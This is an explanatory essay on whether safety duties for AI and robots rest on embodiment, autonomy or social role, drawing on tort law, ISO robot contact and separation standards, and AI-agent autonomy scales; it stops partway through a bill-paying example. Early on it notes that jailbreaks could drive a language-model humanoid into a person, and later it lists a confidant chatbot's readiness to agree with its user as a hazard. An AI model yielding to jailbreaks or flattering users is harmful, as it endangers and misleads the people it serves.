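# Do AI safety obligations depend on embodiment, autonomy or social role?

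## What does it mean to base a safety duty on a body, on autonomy or on a role?

A safety obligation is a duty to keep a product or activity from injuring people, or to pay for the injuries it causes. Legislators, courts and standards bodies impose many such obligations on the firms that make and use robots and artificial intelligence, but they do not agree on what should trigger them. Some rules depend on what a machine can physically do, others on how far it acts without human supervision, and others on the role it fills in someone's work or life, such as nurse, companion or tool. For a long time the choice made little practical difference, because these features usually came in the same combinations. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier industrial robots as having bodies but little capacity to reason, and earlier chatbots as having some capacity to reason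 but no bodies. Developers can now put the same general-purpose model into either a robot or a chatbot.

The same language model, with identical parameters, could be deployed in three ways. A software company sells it as a text assistant, and a lonely man comes to confide in it every night. A car-parts maker uses it to turn work orders into sequences of moves, which the motors of a factory arm carry out. A robotics firm uses it to control a home-care humanoid that chats with an old woman, judges when she needs help and lifts her out of bed.

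All three products share any flaw in the model, but the consequences differ. Perlo and colleagues point out that robots that run on language models inherit the models' weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). Someone who jailbreaks the confidant gets text that its maker meant to block, while someone who jailbreaks the humanoid may be able to drive it into a person. Ordinary mistakes also have different consequences. A text assistant that misidentifies an object in a photograph gives a wrong description, but a robot that makes the same error may plan its actions around the wrong object.

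In the United States, this does change what the makers owe. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. (Tort is the law of civil wrongs, and negligence is a failure to take reasonable care.) Negligence law protects people broadly from physical harm, but from emotional and financial harm only in narrow circumstances. If careless testing of the model leads the arm to crush a hand, or the humanoid to drop the woman, the victim has a claim. If the same carelessness leaves the confidant's user in severe distress but physically unharmed, he probably has none. If he died by suicide, ordinary negligence could apply again. The developer's duty therefore depends on harm to the victim's body, whether or not the machine has a body of its own.

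The firm that sells the humanoid also faces products liability, a partly stricter regime for defective goods, because the humanoid is a tangible product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software on its own counts as a product. EU law classifies the three deployments in yet another way, based partly on the use the provider specifies for each.

A framing is the feature that a rule uses to assign safety duties. Embodiment means having a physical body that can move, push, grip or fall, and so injure people directly. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving or supervising them. Social role is the position a system fills in someone's life or work. The confidant has no body and very little autonomy, since it only answers when its user writes, but it has a large role in his life. The arm has a body but hardly any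 role beyond that of a tool, and its autonomy depends on whether an engineer approves each plan before the motors start. The humanoid has a body, a high degree of autonomy and a large social role, so it is a poor test of which feature matters.

None of these framings puts a duty on the machine. Barfield, Weng and Pagallo observe in *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* that robots cannot be legal persons under current law. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, call human beings "the real parties in interest", meaning the people and companies that design, train, host and use the software. California's legislature has barred defendants from arguing, as a defence to civil liability, that the AI acted autonomously. "The humanoid must not drop her" is therefore shorthand for the separate duties of the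 model's developer, the robot's manufacturer, the care agency that sends the robot to her flat, and perhaps the relatives who change its settings.

### Using a feature, predicting harm, justifying a duty

The claim that safety duties "depend on" embodiment can mean three things. It may mean that current rules use a body as the trigger for a duty, which a reader can check in the rules. It may mean that machines with bodies hurt more people, or hurt them worse, than machines without, which only data on injuries and use can settle. Or it may mean that a body is a good reason to impose a duty, which is an argument about fairness, control and cost. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, but people debating robots easily slide from one to another.

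Suppose that conversations with the confidant after midnight are associated with more self-harm than conversations at noon. The hour would then predict harm, but that alone would not give the company a duty to switch the service off at midnight. The likeliest explanation is that people in distress are awake, and closing the service might make their night worse. A role can also create a duty without predicting harm. A trustee owes the beneficiary loyalty however rarely trustees steal, because the duty comes from the trust and from the beneficiary's inability to check.

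### The older legal patterns

Each framing has an ancestor in the law of accidents, and the ancestors show what each can and cannot do.

A safety duty based on embodiment draws on strict liability for dangerous things and activities, which is liability without proof of carelessness. *Strict Liability*, a Lewis & Clark Law School course handout, reproduces the standard American formulation from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law. An activity is "abnormally dangerous" if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. In one of the handout's problems, a farmer burns off straw with every sensible precaution, but about one such fire in ten escapes anyway. Similarly, anyone who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it does, while the owner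 of an ordinary domestic animal is strictly liable for an attack only if they already knew, or had reason to know, that the animal was unusually dangerous for its kind.

The home-care humanoid would probably escape the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. If good engineering makes falls rare, the risk that remains when people take care is no longer highly significant, and if the robots sell well, they pass into common usage. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, calls the uncommonness requirement a serious policy mistake because it excludes every common dangerous activity from strict liability. His criticism also illustrates the earlier distinction, since courts use rarity as a trigger even though it doesn't measure danger.

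Basing a safety duty on autonomy draws on a different legal idea, responsibility for those who act on one's behalf. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Ayres and Balkin apply this idea to software in three ways. A person who uses an AI program is responsible for what it does for them, as a principal is for an agent; a firm can be negligent in training or supervising the program, as it can with staff; and a firm that hosts a program for others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. They argue that because programs lack intentions, courts should judge the conduct by objective standards such as reasonable care. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise treat AI systems as agents without personhood, whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable humans through existing doctrines.

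Ramakrishnan doubts that the employment analogy extends that far. An AI agent sent online to buy party supplies might defraud a stranger in an unrelated exchange. A human employee who did that would be acting outside the scope of the job, and the employer would not normally be liable. Similarly, when a developer publishes its model for anyone to download and a stranger runs a copy on his own computer, the model no longer acts for the developer in any recognisable sense, however careless the release. The analogy fits the factory arm much better, because the car-parts maker runs it on its own premises for its own business. It works where someone has kept control of the system, which is often not the case with more autonomous systems.

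Role is the oldest of the three bases for a duty. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts casebook, recounts that at common law a person once owed a duty to act, or to compensate a loss, mainly when they had a particular relationship with the victim. The general duty to take care with one's own risky conduct came later, and relationships still add to it. A shop, unlike its other customers, must help a customer who collapses in the aisle. Someone who volunteers a service without being obliged to must then perform it with reasonable care, according to CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability*. Fiduciaries, such as trustees, owe the highest standard of care to the people they serve. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. This principle matters a good deal for the humanoid, because a care agency could not then defend itself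 over a fall by saying that a machine did the lifting.

The confidant is a harder case because its relationship with the user is unclear. The company may have sold it as an all-purpose assistant but hinted at friendship in its advertising, and the user may have made it the only one he talks to. The role the company assigns, the role it advertises and the role the system actually fills can all differ.

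These patterns also overlap. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, bases strict liability on failed relationships. It argues that handing a machine a task that affects others can be a failure of care toward them, even when the choice was reasonable. On this view, driverless cars and facial recognition, the standard examples of duties based on body and autonomy, fall under something close to a role-based duty.

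Scholars disagree about whether to keep the patterns apart. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) want different rules for different applications and types of harm, with negligence, products liability and strict liability each governing part of the field. Ramakrishnan prefers to build on the general duty of reasonable care, because one foundation model can be a speaker, a tool and an agent, and specialised doctrines fit only some of its uses. The disagreement is partly about what a court can observe. Separate rules look attractive if judges can reliably tell the three deployments apart, but much less so if the same model switches between uses within an afternoon.

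### Calo's three qualities and Balkin's reply

The best-known account of what is legally special about robots is law professor Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). It defines a robot as a system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world, and it identifies three essential qualities of robots.

One possible basis for a safety duty is embodiment. American courts have long protected software firms by refusing compensation for purely economic loss, so hardly anyone would think of suing when a word processor destroys a manuscript. That protection does not extend to physical injury. Robots combine the unpredictability of software with the ability to injure people, and two physically identical robots may behave quite differently because of a small difference in code.

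Calo calls the next quality emergence, meaning useful behaviour that nobody can predict in detail. He prefers the word to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine decides and intends. Emergence is a legal problem because fault usually depends on foresight or control. When a barrel falls from a warehouse window, a court may infer negligence because the owner had exclusive control of it. When several robotic systems, with code from several firms, have treated a hospital patient, perhaps nobody had exclusive control.

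Social valence is people's tendency to react to robots as if they were living agents. Calo repeats the story of a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a disabled robot. Tort law compensates people hurt while rescuing a person but not those hurt while rescuing a possession, and it is not obvious which rule applies to that soldier.

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, accepts most of the observations but rejects the idea that technologies have essential qualities. He argues that a technology's salient features depend on how people use it and on existing law. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home, but few would say so now. Physical injury looks special to lawyers largely because judges and Congress had already limited liability for other digital harms. Automated trading can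 destabilise a securities market without touching anyone, and people attribute life to machines that speak as well as to machines that move.

Balkin replaces social valence with the "substitution effect", in which people let a machine stand in for a human or an animal, but only for certain purposes, and withdraw that status when it suits them. Firms are similarly selective about responsibility, claiming credit for what their systems produce but pleading unpredictability when the systems do damage. On this view, the law's task is to divide rights and duties among the humans involved.

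Balkin's reply is more convincing in the case of the confidant, whose significance depends entirely on how one man uses it. Inspecting the product would not reveal that use. But a legislator who writes a rule before the product goes on sale cannot wait to see how people use it, and an inspector needs something to check, such as the force of a motor, a missing approval step or the words of an advertisement. Features can stand in for expected use, provided that someone revises the choice of features when the use changes.

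Calo's qualities also match the three framings only loosely. Cofone (2018) adapts them to AI agents and splits emergence into agency and unpredictability. The split is useful because autonomy and unpredictability can occur separately. A factory arm that repeats one fixed programme all night without supervision is autonomous but entirely predictable. Nobody can predict what the confidant will write next, even though it writes only in reply to its user.

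### Hazard, harm, incident and exposure

Testing whether a feature predicts harm requires four more terms: hazard, harm, incident and exposure. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the moving mass of the arm or the confidant's readiness to agree with whatever its user believes. Harm is the damage itself, such as a broken wrist, a death, lost savings or a psychological injury. An incident is an event in which a hazard led to harm or nearly did, and incident databases contain only those that somebody noticed and reported. A hand caught in a gripper is easy to recognize as an incident, but a man's slow withdrawal from his friends over a year of nightly chats has no single date and may never be recorded. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in hours, miles or users, and dividing the number of harms by it gives a rate.

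Comparing the risk from different robots requires knowing how long people spend near them, as well as how many they injure. In a hypothetical year, factory arms injure 40 people over 20 million hours of work near them, and home-care humanoids injure 10 over 500,000 hours. The arms cause four times as many injuries, but their rate is 2 per million hours and the humanoids' is 20, so an hour near a humanoid is ten times as risky.

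Trends mislead in the same way. The number of industrial robots per 10,000 workers worldwide rose from 66 in 2015 to 126 in 2020, according to industry figures that Barfield and colleagues cite. If each robot had kept injuring people at the same rate, injuries per 10,000 workers would have risen by about 91 percent, and a newspaper could have correctly reported that robot injuries had nearly doubled.

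For an AI confidant, even the unit for measuring risk is uncertain. An hour of conversation is not comparable with an hour beside a moving robot arm, and a rate per million users must be compared with the rate among equally lonely people who never opened the app. Without that comparison, a high rate of self-harm among users could mean that the product injures people or that it attracts people who were already at risk.

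## What do robot standards require because a machine can injure people?

The most detailed safety duties based on embodiment are in the engineering standards for industrial robots. These standards turn physical dangers, such as a moving arm crushing a hand against a table, into figures that an engineer can check. The central one is ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its first part in 2006 and the current editions of both parts in February 2025. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that fits the bare robot with a gripper, programs it and installs it where it will be used. In the earlier example of the factory arm, the car-parts maker might hire an integrator or do that job itself.

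Firms adopt ISO standards voluntarily, but the law gives them good reasons to. Following the European version of Part 2, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), is one way to meet the requirements of EU machinery law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, regulators will presume that a firm that follows it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. In a negligence case, a firm that had ignored the standard would find it harder to show reasonable care.

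### From a hazard to a duty

The process begins with a risk assessment. Someone lists the hazards, estimates how likely each is to hurt a person and how badly, and decides which risks must be reduced. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions chapter by chapter. The older Part 1 listed six matters that a manufacturer had to consider, including unexpected start-up. The new one replaces that list with a single requirement to assess the robot under ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk. The scope now also includes misuse that a firm can reasonably foresee. If everyone knows that workers reach past a moving gripper, it is no defence that the instructions forbade it.

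ISO 12100 ranks the ways to reduce a machine's risks. The designer must first try to remove the hazard, for example by choosing a lighter arm or rounding the gripper's edges. If that is not enough, the designer adds a safeguard such as a fence, a laser scanner or a limit on the arm's force. Warnings and training come last, for whatever risk remains, since a warning sign, unlike a rounded edge, works only on people who read and remember it.

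Many safeguards depend on electronics, which can fail, so the standards set a required reliability for each safety function. A safety function is one whose failure would raise the risk, such as stopping when a scanner detects someone. The required reliability is given as a performance level from a to e, and each level covers a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour of operation. The average must be below one dangerous failure per million hours at level d and below ten at level b.

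The 2011 edition of Part 1 required level d for every robot. The 2025 edition keeps level d for most robots but accepts level b for Class I robots, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as having a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second. This rule is based on embodiment, because three physical quantities determine how reliable the electronics must be, regardless of the robot's intelligence or job. Part 2 is more flexible. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, it assigns a default level to almost every conceivable safety function, but the designer may instead determine the level through a fuller risk assessment.

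A thousand robot arms that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate four million hours. Across that fleet, level d allows a given safety function to fail dangerously up to four times a year, and level b allows up to forty. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because a person also has to be in the way at that moment. The duty is to keep the failure rate low, so a firm can fulfil it completely and still have an accident.

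In the last step, validation, the integrator shows that the finished installation works as the assessment assumed. Part 2 has separate clauses for checking guards, safety function settings and, where the robot may touch people, the forces and pressures on the body.

### How hard may a robot hit someone?

A fence keeps people out of a robot arm's reach. Without one, someone has to decide how hard the arm may hit a person. ISO first set such limits in 2016 in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has since moved most of its content into Part 2 of ISO 10218. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 edition kept the method for calculating contact limits unchanged.

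The limits come mainly from experiments on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice as much force as for sustained pressure, because tissue tolerates short loads better.

An engineer cannot program a robot to avoid causing pain, but can program a maximum speed. To get from one to the other, imagine the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H at rest, with the tissue between them acting as a spring of stiffness k. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until for an instant both move together. The compression is greatest at that instant, and so is the force. Conservation of momentum gives their common speed as m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The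 kinetic energy that the pair has lost by then is ½μv², where μ is the "reduced mass", given by 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. That energy is now in the compressed tissue, and a spring under force F stores F²/(2k). Therefore

E = F²/(2k) = ½μv², and v_max = F_max/√(μk).

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which nothing bounces. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption doesn't affect the limit, even though real collisions involve some rebound, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

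Suppose the factory arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries a 2 kg component. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as the load plus half the moving mass, or 12 kg. Its table gives both the hand and the chest a force limit of 140 newtons for sustained contact, which doubles to 280 for a brief impact. The hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The chest is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, and heavier, at 40 kg. The pinned rows below treat the body part as unable to move, so μ is the robot's 12 kg.

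| Contact | Force limit | Reduced mass μ | Energy limit | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 0.52 J | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 9.23 kg | 1.57 J | 0.58 m/s |
| Hand, pinned against a table | 140 N | 12 kg | 0.13 J | 0.15 m/s |
| Chest, pinned against a wall | 140 N | 12 kg | 0.39 J | 0.26 m/s |

A robot arm has to move less than half as fast near a person's chest as near a free hand, even though the chest can absorb three times as much energy. A free hand is so light that the arm knocks it aside before much force builds up, while the torso mostly stays where it is. If there is a hard surface behind the person, the hand needs the lower speed instead. A table under the hand cuts the permitted speed to a ninth of what it is for a free hand, even though the table is not part of the robot.

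Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification does not treat a trapped body part as a separate case in its formula, and only swaps the higher force limit for the lower one. Someone who did just that for the pinned hand would keep the reduced mass of 0.57 kg and get 0.68 m/s, more than four times the 0.15 m/s that the physics supports for this arm. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of Part 2 had a reduced-speed mode that treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. That threshold also looks doubtful, since it is higher than the 0.15 m/s calculated for the pinned hand.

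*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared the formula's results with measured impacts for two commercial arms. At a given point in the workspace, the formula allowed a UR10e to move at 0.26 m/s, and the measured safe speed without padding was 0.25 to 0.3 m/s. The formula allowed a KUKA iiwa only 0.16 m/s, although the bare arm stayed within the limits at 0.25 m/s. The error comes partly from estimating an arm's effective mass as half its moving mass, because effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the estimate was often too cautious but missed a real hazard in some poses. An integrator who relies on the formula alone will therefore sometimes lose output unnecessarily and occasionally run the arm too fast, which is a good reason to measure the finished installation.

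The experimental basis is also narrow. ISO/TS 15066 states that its limits rest on few data and may change. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and their pain thresholds do little to show how much force would injure the skin or bones of a frail 85-year-old woman. Fraunhofer IFF (2021) has since used a pendulum and a pressure probe on more than 100 volunteers to calculate new limits for the same 29 places on the body, this time for impacts as well as slow pressing.

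### How far away must it stay?

Speeds like these are slow for a factory. The alternative is to let the arm run fast while nobody is near and make it stop before anyone can reach it, which the standards call speed and separation monitoring. The required distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) explains how to calculate each term. In this example, a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed the standards assume when nobody measures it. The arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The last three values are plausible assumptions for a scanner and a robot.

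| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.05 m |
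| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.01 m |
| S | Required distance | 1.15 m |

More than half of the total distance comes from the person walking toward the robot. Better brakes reduce both that part and the distance the robot travels while stopping, because the robot stops sooner.

The calculated distance is only as accurate as the stopping figures used. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example with very fast sensors in which an arm moving at 5 m/s needs only 0.236 m, before adding C and Z_d. The example assumes that the arm takes 0.1 seconds to stop but travels only 5 centimetres in that time. An arm that braked evenly from 5 m/s over 0.1 seconds would travel 25 centimetres, which would increase the distance to 0.44 m.

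A laser scanner near the floor often monitors two zones around a robot arm. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the arm runs at full speed while the outer zone is empty, slows proportionally as a person approaches, and stops when they enter the inner zone. The paper proposes recording where workers stand and walk, then adjusting the zones and speeds to match. Two identical arms in different workshops would then get different limits because the people around them move differently.

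ISO's contents list for the 2025 edition marks the annex on separation distances as normative, so a firm that claims to comply must follow it. The annex with the contact limits is informative, so it offers guidance rather than requirements.

### Why the standard no longer speaks of collaborative robots

Manufacturers have long sold light, rounded, force-limited arms as "collaborative robots", or cobots. The 2025 edition of Part 2 drops the term. Its introduction explains that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative (ISO, 2025). An application here includes the arm, the tool, the workpiece, the program and the supporting machinery. The practical reason for the change, according to Zanella and colleagues, is that people who believe a cobot is safe by design may not bother with adequate control measures.

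The contact formula supports ISO's view. The tabulated force limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and the permitted speed is proportional to that area. If the 12 kg arm has a broad, padded gripper, the 1.35 m/s limit for a free hand is sensible. If it has a tool whose edge touches only a tenth of a square centimetre, the limit drops to about 0.14 m/s. With a blade, no useful speed may be safe. The load also matters. In ISO's example, a small hot metal bolt can be dangerous to handle near people, while a large box of paper tissues is harmless. So does the workspace, as the earlier case of a hand with a table under it showed.

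A manufacturer can therefore promise that an arm has certain capabilities, such as a reliable force limit, but not that it is safe to work beside. Its safety, and a large part of the duty, depend on choices the integrator makes later. Robot engineers themselves thus recognize that the duty doesn't follow from embodiment alone, so an inspector couldn't settle it by examining the arm at the factory.

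The standard's scope also depends on where and how a robot is used. ISO (2025) limits Part 2 to industrial settings and excludes healthcare, consumer products, robots that serve the public, and the lifting of people. An industrial setting is a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, and where the people present are working adults. If a hospital installs the car-parts maker's arm beside a patient's bed, ISO 10218 no longer applies, even though the arm is unchanged. The home-care humanoid is excluded on several of these grounds.

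It would instead come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots" and sorts them into mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers, so even a standard about physical hazards starts with the robot's job. ISO is revising it to cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* records that a final draft was registered in July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed that draft as awaiting approval, with the 2014 edition in force until then. A separate working draft, ISO 25874, would set out requirements common to industrial and service robots.

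### When cutting the power is dangerous

Nearly all machine safety relies on switching the machine off as a last resort. Under the ordinary standards, an emergency stop cuts power to the motors, either at once or after a controlled halt. This works well for an arm on a fixed base because brakes hold the joints, and the 2025 edition of Part 1 explicitly requires the arm to stay in a safe position if the power fails.

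A humanoid on two legs stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If someone cuts the power, it falls. Take a robot of 60 kg whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m as it goes down. It releases

E = mgh = 60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules.

The energy limit for the chest in the earlier example was 1.57 joules, so the fall releases about 300 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the danger of a typical fall, because the floor absorbs most of the energy and often nobody is in the way. But a person holding the robot's arm or lying in bed beneath it may well be in the way. Locking the joints doesn't prevent the fall, because a rigid robot on two feet still topples.

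*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that no response is safe in every situation. Stopping at once can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone, and it may be better for the robot to move to whichever state carries the least risk in that task. A humanoid might crouch before it switches off. If its centre of mass then has only 0.2 m to fall, the fall would release about 120 joules. But crouching requires power and working sensors and software during the emergency. Engineers have usually had to make sure that a machine stops reliably, but they must also make sure that a humanoid keeps balancing reliably, which makes its balance software a safety function.

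No published ISO standard yet deals with industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright. When ISO sent members a proposal for one, it noted that ISO 10218 does not address risks from mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. The resulting project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft out for consultation, an early stage with several votes still to come. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a components supplier that sits on the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timetable, which would mean completion in mid-2028. A second part, on installing such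 robots, is to follow.

ISO 25785-1 will not cover homes or robots whose speed and direction a remote operator controls. China is planning a broader set of standards. In August 2026, Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported a government ministry's draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, on subjects ranging from grading robots' capabilities to ethics and social impact. In July, the ministry had counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models and was preparing for deployment on the scale of 10,000 units.

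### Humanoids in American homes

Consumers can already buy such machines. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, notes that the American company Figure AI put its third humanoid into homes for testing in late 2025, and the Chinese company Unitree began shipping a home-capable model for $4,900 the same year. He finds that a compliance officer would have to follow a patchwork of rules before selling one in the United States.

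The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the main federal regulator, has no mandatory standard for AI-enabled home robots. Its methods suit products that change little after leaving the factory, but a home robot may learn from its owner or receive a new AI model overnight. No single body has authority over the whole problem, parts of which fall to the Federal Trade Commission, the workplace safety agency and the states. If a home robot misbehaves, it isn't clear which agency should collect and study the report. Ingold also describes ISO 13482 as updated in 2025, but only its final draft was registered then.

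The gap is narrower than the title of his article implies. American law already requires firms to tell the CPSC about defects that could create a substantial hazard, the agency can seek recalls, and people injured by a humanoid can sue. But no specific requirement applies before the sale, so nobody has to show how the robot falls, how hard its hand can close or what it does when the battery runs out.

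Ingold proposes tiers of duty "by physical capability and autonomy level". Smart speakers would be at the bottom, then robots that move but have no working arms, then home robots with arms and hands. The top tier would be for humanoids that care for old people, children or patients. The same humanoid would move up to this tier, with no change in its body or autonomy, when it switched from folding laundry to helping someone out of bed, so the proposal's strictest duties depend on role. He would also link the tiers to liability. Firms that followed the recognised safety framework would be liable only if they were negligent, while those that did not would be strictly liable. This would depend on standards that do not yet exist for home humanoids.

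### What contact limits leave out

Even if the home-care humanoid meets every contact limit, it could make the old woman lose her balance with a push too gentle to cause pain. Zanella and colleagues observe that a heavy robot has energy left after the first impact, which can set the person moving, and the formula for peak force does not capture what happens next. A push that may only make a factory worker step backwards could make her fall and break a hip.

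She could also be afraid of the robot. If it moves at a permitted speed but comes up behind her without warning, she might lie awake at night. She might also give up visits from friends because the robot is company enough. Measuring force would not detect either effect. Researchers have also paid less attention to such effects, and one reason must be that force is much easier to measure than loneliness. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer address ethical and social questions such as trust and perceived safety.

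A robot run by learned software can also injure people by choosing the wrong action, even when every movement is within the limits. A humanoid may hand over the wrong pills slowly and gently, or set a pan of hot oil where a child can reach it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that "a stable controller may faithfully execute an unsafe objective". Safety training for language models does not solve this problem, because it deals mainly with harmful text. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction with no harmful words can lead to a dangerous action in the wrong surroundings. For example, "Put the pan down here" is dangerous if the pan is hot and a child can reach it.

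The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 goes somewhat beyond mechanics by requiring manufacturers to assess cyber threats. Where a threat could create a risk, they must protect the robot's communications and check who is giving it commands. These measures would help against intruders but wouldn't stop a robot from misunderstanding its owner.

Feng and colleagues want developers to check each plan against physical constraints before the robot carries it out, and to keep separate hardware safeguards that can block a dangerous command whatever the model outputs. They also suggest ways to measure properties that have no unit like the newton, such as injecting faults and recording how often and how quickly the robot recovers. Checking a plan against physical constraints can establish that the robot is able to lift the pan and has a clear path. It is much harder to predict whether a child will come into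 the kitchen a minute later, and that prediction again depends on a learned model.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six evidence-based levels of trustworthiness, from T0 for a robot with no substantiated claim to be trustworthy up to T5 for one that stays trustworthy while its makers keep changing it. A robot's level would apply only to a particular configuration, set of tasks and environment, much as ISO now validates an application rather than a robot arm, and a material change would require new evidence. The scheme is a non-binding research proposal and sets no common threshold for acceptable risk. If a regulator adopted something like it, a firm would have to show that the old evidence still held before sending a new model to 10,000 home robots.

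## Which duties change when a system acts with less supervision?

The ISO contact limits are the same whether an engineer programmed a robot arm's movement or a model generated it a moment ago. Supervision still matters, because someone watching a machine can stop it, and a law can reasonably hold that person accountable for failing to. When nobody is watching, lawmakers have to decide whether the duty to intervene lapses or passes to someone else. They also need a way to measure how much supervision a system has, and existing scales measure different things.

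### What the autonomy scales measure

The best-known scale is J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, which sorts driving automation into six levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise them in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 one automated function assists, and at Level 2 several work together, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under its specified conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

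These levels describe how a person and a car divide the work of driving, including who responds when something fails, and where that division applies. They don't measure how well the car drives or how much damage it could do. A slow shuttle driving around a car park with nobody on board can be Level 4, while a car that steers itself at motorway speed as its driver supervises is Level 2.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's 2017 technical report on medical equipment, IEC TR 60601-4-1, splits a clinical function into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. The degree of autonomy depends on how much of each the equipment does. An insulin pump might read a patient's glucose and calculate a dose by itself but wait for a nurse to confirm it. The report offers guidance and sets no requirements.

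Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving scale to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through software tools or machines. Their levels, A.0 to A.5, depend on how much the person or firm the agent acts for (the "principal") must direct or oversee it. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, the Go-playing program AlphaGo at A.3 and Waymo's driverless car at A.4. They advise against building A.5 systems unless developers robustly align them, limit their capabilities and contain what they can affect.

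*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. The paper distinguishes autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could be highly autonomous because it runs unsupervised all day, yet be able to do very little.

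| Scale | What it classifies | What raises the level |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | A driving feature | The car takes over more of the driving, then the response to failures, then all conditions |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | A clinical function | The equipment does more of the monitoring, generating, selecting and executing |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | An AI agent | The agent needs less direction and oversight from its principal |
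| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's part in an agent's work | The user has fewer ways to take part |

### Paying one bill in five ways

Suppose an agent has access to a man's email and bank account. A gas bill for £640 arrives. It looks normal, but a fraudster has changed the gas company's account number on it. The model, its tools and the forged bill are the same in all five cases.

- **Operator (level 1).** He reads the bill and makes the payment himself. The agent summarises the bill or fills in a field when he asks.
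- **Collaborator (level 2).** The agent drafts a plan and they share the work. It checks the amount against his meter readings while he enters the payment, and he can take over its part at any time.
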